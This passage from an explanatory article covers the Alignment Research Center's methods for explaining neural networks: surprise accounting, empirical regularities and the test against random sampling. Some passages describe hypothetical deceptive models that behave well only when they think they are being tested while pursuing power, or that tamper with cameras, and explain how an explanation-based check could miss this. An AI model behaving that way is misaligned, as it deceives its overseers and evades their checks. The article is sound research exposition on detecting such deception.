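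Daniels considers other versions that use recordings. Fitting a separate distribution to each layer leaves the intermediate layers with no influence on the predicted output, which defeats the purpose of explaining how the network gets from those layers to the output. He suggests adding a consistency penalty, which measures how surprising each layer's fitted distribution is given the previous one. In ARC's example, the first layer's distribution still implies a coin flip at the second, so the penalty is the same 1 bit per input as before.

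### Components that work against the behavior

Searching for low total surprise can also lead to cherry-picking. Adding a true fact may make an estimate worse, so a search that keeps only what improves the estimate leaves out any parts of the network that work against the behavior. Researchers have repeatedly found such parts in networks. Removing them can make a network better at a task, and researchers don't fully understand why they are there.

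Daniels gives an example with three components. The following numbers make it concrete. Suppose a network gives the right answer to yes/no questions, and each component adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of that answer. Component A adds 6, B subtracts 6 and C adds 6. Log-odds of 6 mean a probability of 99.75 percent, and log-odds of 0 mean a coin flip. If each component takes 20 bits to describe, the scores for 1,000 questions are:

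| Components in the explanation | Log-odds of the right answer | Surprise of the explanation | Residual surprise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A | 6 | 20 | 3.6 | 23.6 |
| A and B | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 60 | 3.6 | 63.6 |

The search stops at A. That explanation predicts the answers as well as the full one and takes 40 fewer bits, but it leaves out that the network needs C to overcome B.

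The omission matters when someone uses the explanation to detect a right answer given for the wrong reason, as in the case of the diamond in the vault. Suppose that on some new input C adds nothing and another component, D, adds 6 instead. The network gives its usual answer for a different reason. The explanation that contains only A predicts that answer with the usual confidence, so the input does not look unusual. The explanation with all three components gives the answer a probability of one half, because C no longer offsets B. The answer then carries 1 bit of surprise, about 280 times the normal amount, so the input stands out.

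One could require the explanation to include the opposing components too. In a debate, two searches take turns adding components, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. ARC found that such debates don't converge in general, though Daniels thinks they might still find most of the important components in practice.

He also suggests searching for an explanation of how the network would perform without the opposing components, instead of how it does perform. In the example, A and C together would then reach log-odds of 12. A alone reaches only 6, so the explanation has to include C. On the new input, the explanation would account for only 6 of the 12, and the change would be visible. This works here because the contributions add up, an assumption that Daniels says clearly fails in general.

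Including every component in an explanation isn't always right either. Suppose a network has a main mechanism and a backup, each enough by itself. If the explanation covers both, an input that only the backup can handle looks ordinary. Daniels thinks it would be reasonable to raise an alarm for that input, which would happen if the explanation covered only the main mechanism.

### Facts that the network learned from data

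The explanations so far all concern calculations, which have reasons inside the network. Much of what a language model does has no such reason. In Matolcsi's example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the events that led to it, but none of that is in the weights. The network learned only that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC calls such a fact an *empirical regularity*, and an explanation has to take it as given.

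The difficulty is deciding which facts to take as given. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two facts. An explanation that derives both from gravity could well take fewer bits than one that lists them separately, so a score that rewards deeper explanations would favor it. But the search would then have to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. Such discoveries could take arbitrarily more computation than training the model, and the search could exhaust its budget before reaching the parts of the model that might hide deception.

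A score that assigns too few bits to brute facts has the opposite problem. Suppose that a model behaves nicely on all of a million test prompts. In Hilton's original scoring, restating this would take many bits, because it would count as a million separate coincidences. But if the score counts only the bits needed to write down a fact learned from data, as it has to for "Obama", then "the model behaves nicely when asked to" might take 30 bits and leave no residual surprise. Now suppose that the model in fact has the goal of gaining power and behaves nicely because it predicts that people are testing it. Describing this goal and the reasoning that connects it to the tests would take more than 30 bits and predict the test results no better, so a search for the best-scoring explanation would select the brute fact.

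Explanations that refer to goals raise the same problem. The best short explanation for why a shop has food on its shelves in the morning is that the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Explaining an AI's actions in a world full of people and other programs will require similar steps. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

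When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was not to draw a sharp line between what needed explaining and what didn't. The score would reflect how important each thing was to explain, and the search would start with the easiest and most important parts. He called this problem *capacity allocation* and knew of no solution. ARC also considered attaching a slow but trustworthy checker that flags catastrophic actions, and then explaining why the combined system almost never flags one. The search could then ignore any part of the model that doesn't affect the checker's verdict, but nobody had a method for finding the parts that do.

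One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that training already solves the problem. A network learns, without being told, to memorize "Obama" and to derive falling apples from something more general, because doing so lowers the loss. A score for explanations would only have to treat a fact as basic when training does. On this view, if a model deceives people on purpose, its good behavior isn't a basic fact for the model, since it works out when to behave well. A skeptic in the thread replied that training favors whatever predicts the data simply. A score for explanations must also reliably account for scheming, even when that doesn't improve the predictions, and use no bits on other details that don't improve them.

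In 2025 ARC had hoped to postpone the question by studying networks that do purely algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number. An ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use could avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Replacing the real data with the output of a second network doesn't help, because the second network also has to learn from real data.

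### ARC's reply in 2026

Paul Christiano almost certainly wrote the 2026 comment that describes estimators with a computing limit and replies to Matolcsi on empirical regularities. His *Returning to ARC* distinguishes "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery", and the reply makes the same distinction in nearly the same words.

Christiano writes that ARC once expected to have to accept some facts about calculations without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was worrying because it gave no reason to treat "the model tells the truth" differently. ARC now holds that every fact about a pure calculation needs an explanation. For a chess program playing a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to work out from the weights how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than someone who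 plays out a batch of games. An explanation may take facts as given only if they concern data from an unknown source.

An explanation can assume facts about the text that the network learned from, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it has to derive facts about what the network computes, such as that the network behaves nicely.

Someone could still present nice behavior as a fact about the data by claiming that the data come from a process that rejects any example on which this model misbehaves. Christiano answers that ARC prefers simple facts, and this one is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it means specifying the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that takes on the order of a trillion numbers. By contrast, the fact about "Obama" corresponds to a tiny set of weights. Christiano therefore doesn't think ARC needs a sharp line between acceptable and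 unacceptable facts. He expects the simplest set of facts about the data, together with the model's calculations, to account for its performance.

He also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which details of a calculation to explain. The explanation covers the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator handles the endless unimportant details by computing for longer.

ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to spend effort on. It would learn these facts using the same kinds of flexible representation that machine learning uses, trained to predict quantities that appear in the explanation. It would aim to learn everything about the environment that affects the model's loss, and so at least everything the model could have learned. This includes facts about outside tools. If an AI does arithmetic with a calculator, the explanation can use the fact that the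 calculator gives accurate results without showing how it works.

The reply answers the worry about nice behavior better than the one about apples and the Moon. An explanation may assume facts about the world, including those about apples and the Moon, but the preference for simple facts still favors gravity. Whether the search would waste effort on physics depends on how it learns about the world. If it learns in much the same way as the model does, it should find gravity only when the model could have found it too. But the aim is to learn at least what the model could have learned, which doesn't limit how much more the search might learn.

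Nobody has tested the separation of data from calculation on a trained network. The separation isn't ARC's main focus, and Christiano expects to be able to test it quickly once ARC can explain networks that do pure calculation. So far, ARC has done that only for tiny networks. The separation is one of the ambitious goals in *Returning to ARC*, and Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving those goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

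A language model's training text is a harder test than the "Obama" example. It contains many conversations in which an assistant behaves well when asked to, a simple fact about the data that both an honest model and a model that only imitates honesty could have learned. An explanation that takes this fact as given would still have to show, from the weights, which of the two models it describes. Researchers could try this on a small scale by writing the rules that generate the training data, so that they know which regularities came from the data. They could then train one network to follow a rule everywhere and another to follow it only when the input looks like a test.

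## Testing an explanation against random sampling

Researchers have computed few totals in bits for trained networks, and since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly judged its explanations by a different test. An explanation passes if an estimator that uses it predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC set out this test in *Competing with sampling* (2025), partly because it had lacked a standard for when an estimate was good enough.

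### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the outputs. If the output has variance $V$ across inputs, the average of $m$ runs has an expected squared error of $V/m$. For an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, $V$ is 0.25. After 10,000 runs the expected squared error is 0.000025, so the typical error is half a percentage point.

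ARC conjectures that an estimator that reasons from the weights can always do as well. It calls this the matching sampling principle, and states it with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $M_\theta$ | A network with layout $M$ and parameters $\theta$ |
| $c$ | A question about the network, drawn at random |
| $x$ | An input, also drawn at random |
| $\pi$ | The explanation |
| $\mathbb{G}_M$ | The estimator for networks with layout $M$ |
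| $\varepsilon$ | The tolerance, which gives sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs |

A question might be how often the network is right when the first number in its input is $c$. The answer is the average of $M_\theta(c,x)$ over all $x$. According to the principle, every layout has an estimator, and every choice of parameters has an explanation, that together meet four conditions at every tolerance:

1. The explanation is short, with $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$, meaning at most a constant times the number of parameters.
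2. The estimator finishes in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, which is a constant times what sampling takes.
3. Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than sampling's:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

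4. The estimator is mechanistic, which roughly means that it works from the network's structure and doesn't generalize from examples.

The right-hand side of the inequality is again $V/m$, with $m = 1/\varepsilon^2$. The same explanation must work for every question and every tolerance.

ARC limits the explanation to about the size of the network for two reasons. It wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, so updating the explanation should take no longer than updating the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than its own size could hold.

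### A cap and a budget in place of a sum

The sampling test keeps the two parts of Hilton's score separate. It caps the explanation's length and measures what the explanation fails to capture as squared error for a given amount of computation, so there is no need to choose a rate for converting operations into bits. The estimator also receives the weights, which don't count toward the explanation's length, so copying them into the explanation gives no advantage.

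Applied to Hilton's circuit, which always outputs TRUE, the two tests give:

| What the explanation points out | Estimated share of TRUE outputs | Squared error | Total surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 0.75 | 0.063 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOTs match | 0.781 | 0.048 | 107.17 |
| Also how the ANDs and ORs match | 1 | 0 | 23 |

One random sample is enough to predict this circuit's output exactly, because the output never varies. Only the full explanation is as accurate. It takes 23 simple checks, compared with 15 gate evaluations for one run, so it stays within a constant factor of the sampling budget. The other explanations are less accurate than sampling, but the squared error falls with each step toward the full explanation, so an unfinished explanation still gets partial credit.

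### A function that depends on ten bits

In an example from ARC, a circuit takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple argument from its gates gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the outputs on all $2^{100}$ inputs were unrelated coin flips, a gap of that size would carry more than $10^{26}$ bits of surprise, so there must be a reason for it.

The reason might be that several gates read the same input. In the circuit "($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$)", treating the two halves as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 1/8, because both halves depend on $x_2$. An explanation would point out this shared input.

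Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 bits affect the output. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases, and suppose it returns 1 on 502 of them, or 49 percent. In 1,024 fair coin flips, 502 or fewer heads come up more than a quarter of the time, so chance is enough to explain the 49 percent. The explanation lists the ten bits but not the 49 percent, which the estimator finds by running the circuit on the 1,024 cases.

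An estimator without time for all of them runs as many as it can and counts each of the rest as one half. If it runs $m$ cases, its expected squared error is $0.25\,(1024-m)/1024^2$, averaged over the ways the 1,024 outputs could have come out. Sampling's is $0.25/m$:

| Runs | Squared error of sampling | Squared error of the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0078 | 0.00024 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
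| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the estimator's squared error is a quarter of sampling's. ARC expects that for most computations, a good estimator will be only slightly better than sampling at some range of budgets, so it conjectures only that estimators can match sampling. It expects estimators to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

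Listing the ten positions takes about 44 bits, and the exact count of 502 adds 5.6 bits of residual surprise, for a total of about 50. Surprise accounting treats the 49 percent as luck, so the explanation doesn't have to predict it, whereas the sampling test requires the estimator to find it.

### Random questions

An earlier version of the principle had no questions, so an explanation could pass by containing the answer. Someone could compute the network's average output in advance and include it in the explanation for the estimator to print. The limit on computation prevents the one-bit cheat, in which the estimator runs the network on every input, but it doesn't prevent this one, because the work was done beforehand.

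Because the questions are random, the explanation has to be useful for more than one number. If $c$ is 20 bits long, there are about a million possible questions, and an explanation limited to the size of a 432-weight network can't hold a million answers. If $c$ were only two bits long, a table of the four answers would fit, so there must be far more questions than parameters.

ARC requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over the questions. It could not require accuracy on every question, because a question might encode a program. The explanation is fixed before the question arrives, so the estimator would have to predict the behavior of the worst possible program without an explanation of that program.

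The remedy fails when every question has the same answer. Let $c$ be the first four inputs of Hilton's circuit and $x$ the other four. The share of TRUE outputs is 1 for every $c$, so the explanation "the output is always TRUE" is short, takes no computation and makes no error. This explanation only restates the circuit's behavior, and Hilton's scoring assigns it 256 bits. In the sampling test, only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic could rule it out.

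### What "mechanistic" means

That condition has no formal definition, but without it the principle would be trivially true, because a sampling method would match sampling. ARC explains it through examples. Suppose an estimator has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it updates only on those 100 inputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. It can return 1 only if given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

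The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied the same reasoning to arithmetic in June 2026. The task is to estimate the average score of all numbers below $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 550 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1, a sampler estimates $(550-450)/1000 = 0.1$. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores are unrelated, so it starts from 0 and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, which gives $100/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000001. ARC allows a mechanistic estimator to pick numbers at random, but not to treat unchecked numbers as if they resembled the checked ones. The only exception is for facts about the data a network learned from, which an estimator may take from samples.

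The second estimate is good only if the scores are unrelated. ARC holds that if they were related, there would be some argument showing why, and an explanation could include it.

Deciding what an explanation may assert without proof is harder. If someone tries a million random settings of a network's parameters and keeps the one with the most extreme average output, that output will typically be about five standard deviations from its expected value. No structure accounts for this, so the explanation can only state that the parameters are unlucky, and the estimator has to accept this without checking it. ARC allows such statements when the search really took place. Requiring explanations that the estimator can verify would mean letting it run $|\theta|$ times longer, which is a trillion times for a large model, and ARC doubts that this is feasible. The statement leaves the total number of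 bits about the same, because picking one setting in a million takes 20 bits and removes about 20 bits of surprise.

ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. An outsider has to rely on those opinions in doubtful cases, including the restatement for Hilton's circuit.

### Results on random networks

Most of the evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights. For these networks, ARC treats the weights as the random question $c$, so no parameters are selected and an explanation would have nothing to contain. The same is true of the random logic formulas and random matrices in Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. These results show that good estimators exist, but they don't test explanations.

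The most detailed results are for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron reads every neuron in the layer before. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended the method that treats each layer's activations as normally distributed. Besides means and covariances, they track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer gives a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$. They proved that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough tolerance, the estimator reaches the accuracy of sampling with about $n$ times less computation.

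The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) then tested networks with the usual cutoff at zero and 256 neurons per layer, using 17 billion samples to find the true averages. Its best estimators were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the paper acknowledges that the estimators often run slower than sampling because nobody has optimized the code.

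The estimators did especially well on rare events. Wu and his co-authors estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs. With that many runs, sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the estimator's typical error was under 30 percent of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695.

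Depth is the main weakness of cumulant methods. In June 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened a public contest for better estimators, with sampling allowed. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give cumulant methods a better chance.

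One contestant measured the effect of both dimensions in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026). The table gives the squared error of a sampling-free estimator divided by that of sampling with matched computation, so the estimator wins wherever the number is below 1:

| Layers | 64 neurons per layer | 256 neurons per layer | 1,024 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
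| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

The first-phase networks were almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes a second-phase entry that tracked third-order cumulants, used a quarter of the computing budget and was in about tenth place. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

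ARC had also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Sampling's squared error after $m$ runs is proportional to $1/m$, and $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows forever, so the sum of its errors over all budgets is infinite. ARC conjectured that some estimator always has a finite sum. In the ten-bit example, the sum is about 0.125. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported estimators with finite sums for several problems, including random logic formulas. It also reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample. The original principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it.

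### Results on trained networks

An explanation has something to do only when training has selected the parameters, and here the results are much thinner.

In November 2025 ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the explanation. Tracking low-order cumulants doesn't work, because training could make a high-order one the largest. The coefficients fit under the cap as long as the sampling budget is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and ARC believes it can learn them while gradient descent runs. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, but ARC was still looking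 for a faster method for less extreme sizes.

ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, provides a direct comparison of the two tests. ARC applied both to the three small networks discussed earlier:

| Weights | Accuracy | Compared with sampling | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | Far better | About 40 bits, plausibly equal to the selection |
| 32 | 98.5% | About equal | Probably close to the selection |
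| 432 | 95.3% | No adequate estimator | No total |

For the smallest network, a few operations gave the accuracy to within one part in 13,000. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get that close. An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so to check the second estimate, the researchers added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies.

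A hundred sampling runs estimate the largest network's accuracy to within about two percentage points with fewer than 300,000 multiplications, a small amount of computation. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this using only the network's weights, and would consider an estimator that did so for most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough. These networks apply the same weights at every step, and ARC expects even random networks of this kind to be much harder for such estimators than multilayer perceptrons.

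Wu and his colleagues also used their estimator for training, adjusting a small network to reduce the estimated difference between its outputs and those of a larger random network. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the small network's weights moved away from random ones. To fix this, ARC proposes an explanation that specifies which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track and is updated at every training step. ARC describes random networks as the base case of a proof by induction and updating the explanation as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

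### What each test can distinguish

Matching sampling is a threshold that many explanations can pass. Suppose someone adds a true but irrelevant fact, such as the type of one gate, to the list of ten bits. The estimate and the running time stay the same, so both explanations do equally well on the sampling test, but the longer one scores slightly worse in surprise accounting.

An explanation can pass the test even if it is somewhat wrong about the structure. Suppose it lists 11 bits, the ten that matter and one that doesn't. If the estimator checks the 2,048 cases in random order, its squared error is at most 39 percent of sampling's at any budget. The explanation's total surprise is about 53 bits, compared with 50 for the correct list. The sampling test does reflect that the estimator needs twice as many runs to finish, but it gives no reason to prefer an explanation just because it is shorter.

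Beating random sampling also doesn't show that the search for a better explanation can stop, because an estimator that beats it by a factor of a hundred might still miss most of the structure. But surprise accounting gives a total in bits, to which Hilton's stopping test can be applied.

For rare events the threshold is very low. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, an estimate from 10,000 random runs has a squared error of about $10^{-10}$, while an estimator that always answers "never" has a squared error of $10^{-12}$. That is 100 times smaller, and sampling does better only with more than a million runs. Wu and his co-authors therefore measured errors relative to the true probability. The score in bits is nearly as insensitive to rare failures as squared error is.

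The sampling test's advantage is that it is practical. It doesn't require choosing a reference class or rounding precision, or deciding how many inputs to count or whether the outputs are independent. People can prove theorems about squared error, and strangers can compete to lower it. The test does require choosing a distribution of inputs and questions, and an explanation that passes for one set of questions can fail for another.

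ARC still uses surprise accounting, but only to define what it would mean to understand a network fully. In January 2026 it described full understanding as a harder goal than matching sampling, and one it was less focused on. Its June 2026 overview lists five ingredients of its plan for aligning an AI system, of which the first is estimators that match sampling and none is a score in bits.
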